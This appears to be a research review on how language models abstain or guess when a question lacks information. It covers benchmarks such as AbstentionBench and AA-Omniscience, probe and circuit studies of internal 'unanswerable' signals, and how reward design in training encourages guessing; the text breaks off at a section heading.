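Users are less likely to notice a wrong assumption if the answer doesn't state it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found errors of this kind when its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions, and many of the answers were accurate. But where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere, so a user in Scotland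 who received the English rule would have had no sign that it was the wrong one.

Chatbots also sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. The user had left nothing out in these cases, so asking for more detail would not have helped. The chatbot needed a recent source, or at least a date on its answer. When rules varied by nation, it could have asked where the user lived or listed each nation's rule, much as a dose of "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" covers every dog.

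## Comparisons of abstention across many models

Full Fact's 22 questions exposed errors in particular answers, but comparing models takes many more questions and a fixed way of scoring replies. AbstentionBench, released in June 2025, was a broad attempt at this, for which Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more. The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, along with answerable ones to test whether a model abstains too readily.

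The three new datasets adapt mathematics and science tests. Where a problem gave background before its question, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the original and added a copy without the background. Edited this way, the problem about Jay's snowballs would ask only how long he needs to make 60. Fan and colleagues deleted only a single premise, so the missing information should be easier to notice in the new datasets.

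The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels for 88% of a sample of replies.

The judge's errors can hide differences between models. If it misjudged 12% of abstentions and 12% of definite answers, a model that abstained 90% of the time would score about 80%, and one that abstained 10% of the time would score about 20%. In practice, the judge's accuracy varies between datasets. On MediQ, a medical dataset, recall was close to zero, which could not happen if the judge mistook 12% of definite answers there for abstentions. The labeled sample also came from only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

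### Model size

The 20 models tested are all now old. The main comparison covered ten: GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, four Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. The other ten were two reasoning models, two models that had only been pretrained, and the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released at each stage of training.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest average recall, but no model led on every dataset. Models did well on questions that nobody can answer, with almost perfect recall on one such dataset, but struggled with the other kinds, including questions with missing details.

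Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was about the same for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the version with 8 billion. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of size than one between different companies' models, because both models belong to the same family.

The average may hide opposite trends that cancel out. More accurate models tended to abstain more on school mathematics problems with their background information removed, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. This may be because models that are better at arithmetic can detect when a number is missing, while models that remember more facts are more likely to recall an outdated answer.

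### Stages of training

Tülu 3 shows what each stage of later training does to abstention, because its successive versions differ only in the latest stage. Kirichenko and colleagues compared them with Llama 3.1 8B before any such training:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good replies | Usually rises, but falls sharply when the supplied material lacks a detail |
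| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse replies | Usually rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Falls |

The model abstained less often on incomplete material after the three stages than before them. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained few cases of this kind. Part of the drop could also arise because a model with only pretraining may ramble without answering, which the judge could count as abstention. That explanation doesn't apply to the last stage, since the model could already answer questions normally when that stage began.

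To isolate the effect of reasoning training, one study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable problems.

As the limit on s1.1's reasoning increased from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

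Xu and Guan found the opposite on their language puzzles, where written reasoning made Qwen3-235B better at choosing which questions to answer. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Xu and Guan explained when to abstain and used puzzles that take several steps to solve, so a model needed to reason to find the gap. The models in AbstentionBench were not told when to abstain by default, and their training had rewarded reaching an answer or shown examples of it. Both reasoning models in AbstentionBench had also learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so the 24% may not apply to models trained in other ways.

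When the judge evaluated the reasoning as well as the final reply, it found more expressions of uncertainty, including on answerable questions. This was especially true there for s1.1, which had been trained to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. This is another reason not to treat a passing doubt as recognition that information is missing.

Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when a system prompt, which is standing guidance placed before the user's question, described the situations in which they should not give a definite answer. Abstention on answerable questions did not increase much. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix a model's reasoning about uncertainty. But the prompt did not change the models' weights, so at least some of the earlier failures came from default behavior rather than inability.

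### Newer models on incomplete questions

Later studies tested newer models on smaller sets of questions. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained on about a fifth of incomplete questions, and GPT-5 abstained on at most 40% of the problems that Tong and colleagues wrote. Sadi and colleagues gave five open-weight models the same instructions and the same questions with the subject removed:

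| Model | Asked or declined | Wrong, among answers given | Wrong answers with no hedge (full and reduced questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

With 142 questions per model, each figure in the first column is uncertain by about 8 percentage points, so the table does not reliably rank the models on abstention. The models differ more in the other columns, but different models do best in different columns. Nemotron 3 Super gave the fewest wrong answers when it answered, but it was the least likely to hedge its wrong answers.

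In these studies, models released after AbstentionBench still answered most incomplete questions. The studies used different questions and instructions from AbstentionBench, so they can't show whether models have improved since then.

### AA-Omniscience

More recent figures for the strongest models of late 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models receive no documents and cannot search. They are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

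The test's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model gets right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and doesn't answer the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 60%. Its selective risk is 30 out of the 80 questions it answered, or 37.5%. Most of the model's answers are correct, even though its hallucination rate is 60%.

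The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 20 here. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 67.

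### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) gives version 1.1 results for several leading models. The table combines these results with the leaderboard's figures for Claude Fable 5.2. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy, net score or hallucination rate.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
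|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy and the worst hallucination rate of the four. It failed to answer correctly on only about 21 of every 100 questions, but it gave a wrong answer to about 12 of those. The published figures are rounded, so its true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. OpenAI's newest models show the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy. At max effort, its hallucination rate was 59%, and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 55%.

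A model can have a higher hallucination rate and still give fewer false answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers overall because it has learned more facts. As a model learns more facts, fewer questions remain in the rate's denominator, and those may be the ones most likely to mislead it.

The hallucination rate depends on how cautious a model is, as well as on how well it can tell what it knows, so a high rate does not prove that a model misjudges its own knowledge. The imaginary model used earlier to explain confidence thresholds was perfectly calibrated. If it answers whenever it is more than 50% sure, it gets 74 of 100 questions right and 16 wrong, and abstains on 10, for a hallucination rate of 62% and a net score of 58. If it answers only when it is more than 90% sure, it gets 38 right and 2 wrong, and abstains on 60, which lowers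 its hallucination rate to 3% and its net score to 36.

Whether caution is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm an error does. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 gave about 21 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 7 more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This assumes that neither model would change its behavior if its instructions stated how harmful an error is.

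Models that know very little can have the lowest rates. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original version, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%.

Rates can also change quickly between versions of a model. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a drop of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. The effort setting may matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort on the current leaderboard and was 11% at high effort in the October post.

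### Missing knowledge and missing details

AA-Omniscience measures what models do when they don't know a fact. It provides little direct evidence about how they handle questions that omit a detail, because its makers try to remove such questions. Jackson and colleagues describe a draft question that asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the final version specifies the Privy Council case decided in 2020. They deleted another draft, about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price, because no small change would make it clear. They would also revise or delete a question about a dog's dose that didn't mention her weight.

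A low hallucination rate is therefore evidence that a model declines to answer when it can't recall a fact. To decline to give the dog's dose, the model would instead have to notice that the user left out necessary information, even though it knows the drug and can do the arithmetic.

It is unclear whether models good at one are also good at the other. AbstentionBench gives some reason for doubt, since the same models did well on questions that nobody can answer and badly on questions with missing details. Supervised fine-tuning also made Tülu 3 abstain more on most kinds of question but less on incomplete material. The results for Llama 3.1 405B are a further hint. Jackson and colleagues class it among the more reliable models for its low hallucination rate, but in AbstentionBench it abstained about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version.

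A direct check would run the same models on both kinds of test with the same instructions. It would also need answerable questions, to identify any model that abstains on nearly everything.

### What rankings leave out

Instructions can change how a model ranks. AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, whereas AbstentionBench's main results come from models without the helpful system prompt. Sadi and colleagues asked for accurate and concise answers, and Hu and colleagues told models always to answer. A model that follows instructions closely could therefore abstain often on AA-Omniscience but rarely in Hu and colleagues' test, even when it should.

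Grading errors are another problem, though probably a smaller one for AA-Omniscience than for AbstentionBench, because checking a date or a name is easier than deciding whether a long reply full of caveats is an abstention. Human graders make mistakes too, as Sadi and colleagues' two raters did with clarification requests.

Some benchmark questions are underspecified even though they have an official answer. According to Sadi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated that a large share are, and found that rewriting them made models more accurate. Some errors on these tests may therefore come from how the questions are written.

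Questions that leave out a necessary detail can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions do this, and two models know every relevant fact. One model asks for the detail each time and scores 90% on accuracy. The other guesses what the question means, is right 70 times, and scores 97%. The first model's hallucination rate is 0%, while the second's is 100% because all 30 of its failures are wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous or erroneous questions for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, so the benchmark has had some questions like this despite its checks.

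Published questions can also end up in a model's training data. Artificial Analysis keeps many of its questions private, and when it launched version 1.1, it compared models' net scores on the public and private questions. Across 86 models, the scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had gained from seeing the public questions. AbstentionBench has less protection because it consists mostly of older public datasets. If a new model did well on it, researchers would have to check whether the model had learned to notice missing information or had seen the questions before.

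## Evidence from inside the models

A benchmark can show that a model answered "100 mg" without being given the dog's weight, but not why. The model may have failed to detect the missing weight, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining what a model computes before it replies. This requires access to the model's parameters, so most of this work uses fairly small open-weight models, and none of it covers the strongest models of late 2026.

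### Reading and changing hidden states

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer its hidden state for a token is a long list of numbers. The last layer's numbers determine the next token.

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden state as input. It multiplies each number in that state by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "unanswerable" if the total passes a cutoff. Researchers fit the weights on labeled questions, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on new questions.

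A common measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A high score shows that the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may never use it. The information may also have little to do with answerability. If most of a dataset's unanswerable questions are about the future, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "will". To find out whether a signal affects the reply, researchers have to remove, strengthen or replace part of a hidden state while the model runs.

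### A signal in overconfident models

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models questions with passages that did not always contain the answer. They measured how well each method detected unanswerable questions with an F1 score, which is high only if the method catches most of them and raises few false alarms. On questions from Google searches, the replies of one model, Flan-T5, scored 5.7 out of 100 because it answered almost everything. A probe on its last layer scored 86.1. Across all the models and datasets, probes scored between 75 and 91. They also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less well.

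When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the score for Flan-T5's replies jumped to 85.6, while the probe's score stayed almost the same, at 86.2. The hint seems to have changed how the model used information it already had.

Slobodkin and colleagues also intervened on another model, Flan-UL2, by erasing the part of the last layer that a linear probe could use to detect unanswerable questions. The F1 score of its replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model had been using this information. But the last layer is one step from the output, so the erased part may have encoded the upcoming reply "unanswerable" rather than an earlier signal that information was missing. The edit also harmed performance on answerable questions, where exact answers fell from 87.1% to 82.0%.

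### Reasoning models on unanswerable mathematics

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The table shows what they did with 284 such problems, and how well a probe separated these from answerable ones:

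| Model | Abstained | Gave an answer | Did not finish | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 0.88 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 0.91 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 0.94 |

For all five models, the commonest failure was to keep reasoning until the limit of 10,000 tokens, not to give an unsupported answer.

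The probe became more accurate as the reasoning went on, ending above 80% for most of the models. Some of this accuracy may come from the reasoning text. Once a model has written that an operation is undefined, its hidden states will reflect those words, and anyone reading the text could also tell that information is missing.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognized the gap by interrupting their reasoning, for example at the word "wait", and demanding an immediate answer. The models could then reply "I don't know" in more than half of the unfinished cases and in a notable share of the cases that had ended in an unsupported answer. But they gave this reply at fewer interruptions in the failed cases than in the successful ones, so the recognition may have been fleeting. The models could also often explain why a problem was unanswerable when asked, but asking this tells them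 that there is a gap.

A probe can also trigger a warning. When the probe indicated that information was missing, the system inserted an instruction not to guess and made the model finish early. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then abstained on 73.9% of the unanswerable problems, up from 21.1%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about 2 percentage points. Stopping the reasoning early without the warning raised abstention only to 43.5% and increased unsupported answers from 25.0% to 35.2%.

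### One signal or several?

A mathematics problem can lack a quantity, a passage can lack the answer, and a question such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" may have no known answer. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether these cases share an internal signal. They took two datasets of each kind, trained probes on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another. Across six models, the results were:

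| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quantities | The other dataset of missing quantities | 0.77–0.97 |
| Missing passages | The other dataset of missing passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Missing quantities or passages | The other kind | 0.17–0.94 |
| Unknown answers (SelfAware dataset) | Missing quantities (SUM dataset) | 0.46–0.57 |

The third row varies so much because the result depends on the model, the layer and the dataset. A score of 0.17 means the probe mostly ranked the questions backwards.

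Word cues make it doubtful that models represent unknown answers separately, as the last row seems to show. In both datasets of unknown answers, the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a classifier given only their words scored 0.94. The probes may therefore have learned to recognize a style of question. Kamiński and colleagues do not settle this. After they removed the part of the hidden states that word counts could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. Word cues cannot explain the probes' success within SUM, which pairs almost identical problems, because the word classifier scored only 0.24 there.

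Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversations that revealed details gradually. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they indicated that the model had enough information before it did, usually one or two turns too early. Probes trained on conversations did much better overall. But when conversations were compared at the same turn, these probes did no better than a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages.

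Kamiński and colleagues then used the signal to control four of the models. On single questions, the system abstained whenever the probe indicated a gap. This raised the share of correct behavior from 32–43% to 52–61%, depending on the model, but a one-line instruction to abstain achieved 58–66%. The probe's cutoff partly explains the shortfall, because for two models it triggered abstention on nearly every mathematics problem and on none of the questions about passages from SQuAD 2.0.

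In conversations, an outside system used the signal to decide when the model should ask a question. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came when a necessary detail was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random moments. But final success rose for only two models, by about 8 points. It fell by 7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and did not clearly change for the fourth model. Having the model restate all the user's messages before its final answer worked at least as well for every model. Kamiński and colleagues did not alter the signal inside a model, so they do not claim that it causes abstention.

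### Tests with fewer word cues

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured how much such cues matter. On SelfAware, probes of five models scored 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the words scored 0.87. Wagner then used CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. Because the questions with and without false premises come from the same forum, the words-only classifier scored only 0.59, and the probes' scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.73.

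The models did no better when Wagner asked them directly whether a question's premise was sound. Four models' replies scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and the fifth's scored below chance. Telling a model to check premises before answering made it challenge sound premises as well as false ones. For questions like these, the main problem seems to be that the models are poor at detecting false premises.

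Tests with photographs give a different picture. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, wrote questions about unedited photographs, half of which the photograph could not answer, and removed those whose wording gave this away. They asked models each question directly, then asked them whether the photograph contained enough information to answer it:

| Models | Prompt | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions wrongly rejected |
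|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | Answer the question | 11.4% | 0% |
| Eight open models | Judge whether it is answerable | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models | Answer the question | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three closed models | Judge whether it is answerable | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The second prompt made the models more likely to treat any question as faulty, but also much better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. The closed models' score on the decision signal that Xu and Guan used for their language puzzles rose from 0.14 to 0.63.

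Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hidden states contained information about whether a question was answerable even when the model went on to answer without being asked to judge this. He and Chen found a direction in the hidden states that separated answerable from unanswerable questions while the model was judging answerability. When they applied the same direction to hidden states from direct answering, it worked almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.92.

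### The "can't answer" circuit

A circuit is a group of connected parts of a model that together produce a behavior. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and makes the model say it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question is about something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches this circuit off and the model answers. The circuit stays on for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and the model declines to say which sport he plays.

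Anthropic tested this by artificially activating the "known answer" signal for Batkin, and the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess. The same error can happen naturally if the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognizing the name falsely signals knowledge and switches off the default refusal, so the model makes up an answer without overriding any warning.

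This might also explain some answers to questions with missing details. The model's familiarity with prednisone could suppress the "can't answer" circuit even though the dog's weight is missing. That is speculation, since Anthropic's examples concern knowledge of people. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts.

### The "commit-abstain" circuit

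Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that tip it toward answering or abstaining. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, covering unknown answers, incomplete passages and questions that link several facts. Before writing a reply, a model gives every possible first token a score. They compared two of these:

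margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

A margin of zero or more predicts an answer, and a negative margin predicts an abstention. These predictions matched the models' behavior 97.6% of the time. The margin's AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 and averaged 0.81. The margin still predicted an answer for 27% of unanswerable questions.

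To locate the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Attach a dial, from off to fully on, to each of the model's components. These are the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the blocks that process each token separately.
2. Adjust all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. Continue from there with added pressure to turn every dial up, and separately with pressure to turn every dial down.
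4. Keep the components whose dials resist the pressure.

The circuit typically contained about 5% of a model's components. Nguyen and colleagues call the components that stay on "commitment-promoting" and those that stay off "abstention-promoting". These labels can mislead, because a dial's position depends on how a component's effect differs between the two kinds of question, not on whether the component pushes toward answering overall.

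They then strengthened each group by up to three times, which changed the average error rates as follows:

| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components strengthened | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components strengthened | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The labels fit these results, but each change mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. So the changes altered how readily the models answered without making them better at choosing which questions to answer.

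When the abstention-promoting components were removed, models switched from abstaining to answering more often than from answering to abstaining, as expected. Removing the commitment-promoting components had the same effect, although their label suggests the opposite. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components. The commitment-promoting group therefore contains much of the information that separates the two kinds of question.

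Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a push toward answering builds up in the earlier layers and that the late correction is often too weak. Even when the models declined an unanswerable question, the running margin rose through the first 80% of the layers before falling sharply.

They also trained a small classifier on the circuit's components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with about 69% for the models' own margins, which suggests that useful information is lost before the output. Word cues may explain part of this gain, since Kamiński and colleagues could separate one of the three datasets, KUQ, by words alone.

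The margin also covers only common ways of starting an abstention. "What does she weigh?" begins with an ordinary word, so it would probably count as an answer.

### Information that is present but unused

A model can also give an unsupported answer when its context contains everything it needs. Suppose the owner mentions at the start of a long message that her dog weighs 10 kg, and later mentions a neighbor's 20 kg dog. If the model answers "100 mg", the reply looks like a guess made without any weight, but it has a different cause. The right reply is "50 mg", and the model doesn't need to ask for the weight.

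*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial prompts. A prompt might set KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, then ask for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. In most of its errors, it named another word from the list of candidates. A probe on its last layer recovered the correct word in 74% of those cases, versus 2% by chance.

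Distance caused much of the error. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 prompts right, but it got 399 right when Karim and colleagues restated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. They also copied hidden states from successful runs into failed ones and found that late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late processing blocks tended to corrupt it.

These are small models on synthetic tasks, and Karim and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains errors on real documents. But restating the evidence is a useful check, because if a model then answers correctly, the information was in the context and the model had failed to use it. The check doesn't apply when the information is missing, as when the owner never gave the dog's weight.

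### Undetected gaps and ignored gaps

When information really is missing, the evidence supports each explanation for different questions. Models answered unanswerable questions about photographs even though their hidden states distinguished most of them from answerable ones. A hint was enough to make Flan-T5 abstain. The reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested often answered even after writing what information was missing.

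But the same models missed many gaps, and the probes on CREPE found only a weak signal of false premises. In Anthropic's work, gaps also went undetected when a familiar name made the model wrongly register the answer as known.

The signals of a gap also vary in strength, whereas the choice between the two explanations assumes that a model either detects a gap or doesn't. Slobodkin and colleagues found that when models wrongly answered unanswerable questions, the hidden states lay between those for answerable questions and those for questions the models declined. A model may have some signal of a gap, but one too weak to outweigh its tendency to answer. He and Chen suspect that this tendency comes from training that mostly rewards answering, though their experiments do not test this.

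Making a model abstain more readily should help most where the signal is strong, as with the photographs. Where the signal is weak, the model would also decline many sound questions. Wagner looked for a cutoff that would let a model answer at most 15% of CREPE's false-premise questions. On the four models where the guarantee held, the cutoff let them answer only 9% to 25% of the questions without false premises.

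## Experiments that change instructions, grading or training

A cutoff like Wagner's also makes a model decline sound questions, so experiments on instructions, grading and training have to measure both the answers lost and the errors avoided. They also need a standard for when a model should answer, which developers have partly written down.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec, a "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". For tasks that a model understands but carries out badly, such as giving an incorrect medication dosage, OpenAI's advice includes expressing uncertainty. A model that guesses the dog's dose has understood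 the task, but asking a clarifying question would help the owner more than expressing uncertainty.

A model can also make an assumption and say so. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This leaves the model to judge when an assumption is safe enough.

Kalai and colleagues report that the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it has no numbers. It is consistent with any confidence threshold between 0% and 100%, so it doesn't specify whether a model should give an answer at 30% confidence.

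Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for Claude. Anthropic says it wants Claude to show skill and judgment in real decisions. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the constitution's honesty standards. A model could meet that standard by answering "100 mg, but I'm only 10% sure", but the owner would still not have a usable dose.

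### Putting the scoring rule in the question

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how stating the scoring rules in the prompt affects models' answers. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the rules. The rules set a confidence threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for each error.

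They also tried a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two replies agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first reply. If not, it says "I don't know".

The table shows points per 100 questions, without the check and then with it:

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
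|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first column of scores is plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. For GPT-5, the check withheld about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 correct ones. Plain accuracy counts only correct answers, so withholding wrong ones did not raise the score. Across the four models, the check withheld between 3 and 13 correct answers per 100 questions.

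With a penalty of 1, removing a wrong answer gains as much as removing a correct one loses, so the check raised every score, even when the question didn't state the rule. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 5 points to 28.

The result for a stated rule with no penalty needs careful interpretation because Kalai and colleagues changed the check. The rule told the model to make its best guess, so when the two replies disagreed, the system picked the better one instead of abstaining. The original check would still have lowered accuracy. With a stated rule, one system can abstain on tests that penalize errors and guess on tests that don't, so a developer can reduce hallucinations without accepting a lower accuracy score.

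Some models had abstained on questions they could answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini, which had abstained on 63% of questions, improved from 16.0% to 21.8%, passing o4-mini's 20.2%.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a model that judged its chances well and applied the rule poorly could get the same score.

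SimpleQA tests whether models can recall facts, so these results may not carry over to questions that leave out a detail. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

### How rewarding correct answers can teach guessing

The experiment with stated rules shows which systems a test would favor, but it doesn't show that scoring changes what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, the score directly affects what the model learns. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to the same question, scores them, and makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

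Suppose a model gives eight replies to a hard question. Two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". If only correct answers earn a point, the average score is 0.25. "I don't know" scores 0, which is below the average, so training makes it less likely, as it does the wrong answers. Now suppose a correct answer earns half a point and a wrong one loses half a point. The average falls to about −0.19. "I don't know" still scores 0, which is now above the average, so it becomes more likely.

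If only correct answers earn points and every training question has an answer, the model may continue to guess when a question lacks information. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using synthetic mathematics problems that have no answer. A natural remedy is to include such problems in training and reward the model for abstaining on them. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, credit Song and colleagues with applying this kind of reward to abstention.

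Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. This fits the explanation based on rewards, though the two versions of a model can differ in other ways too.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports early experiments that make a more direct comparison. Three small models were each trained on trivia twice, once with points only for correct answers and once with a penalty for errors. Both versions were then scored with a penalty. For every model, the version trained with the penalty scored higher on both test sets. For Qwen3-14B, the gain was 0.17 points per question on one set and 0.31 on the other, where a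 correct answer was worth at most 0.4.

A penalty can still fail to teach abstention. Terven and colleagues point out that if all eight sampled replies are definite answers, raising the penalty in their scoring rule lowers every score by the same amount. Each score's difference from the average stays the same, so the higher penalty doesn't change the training. A model has to say "I don't know" at least occasionally before training can reinforce that reply.

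### Judging whether a question is answerable first

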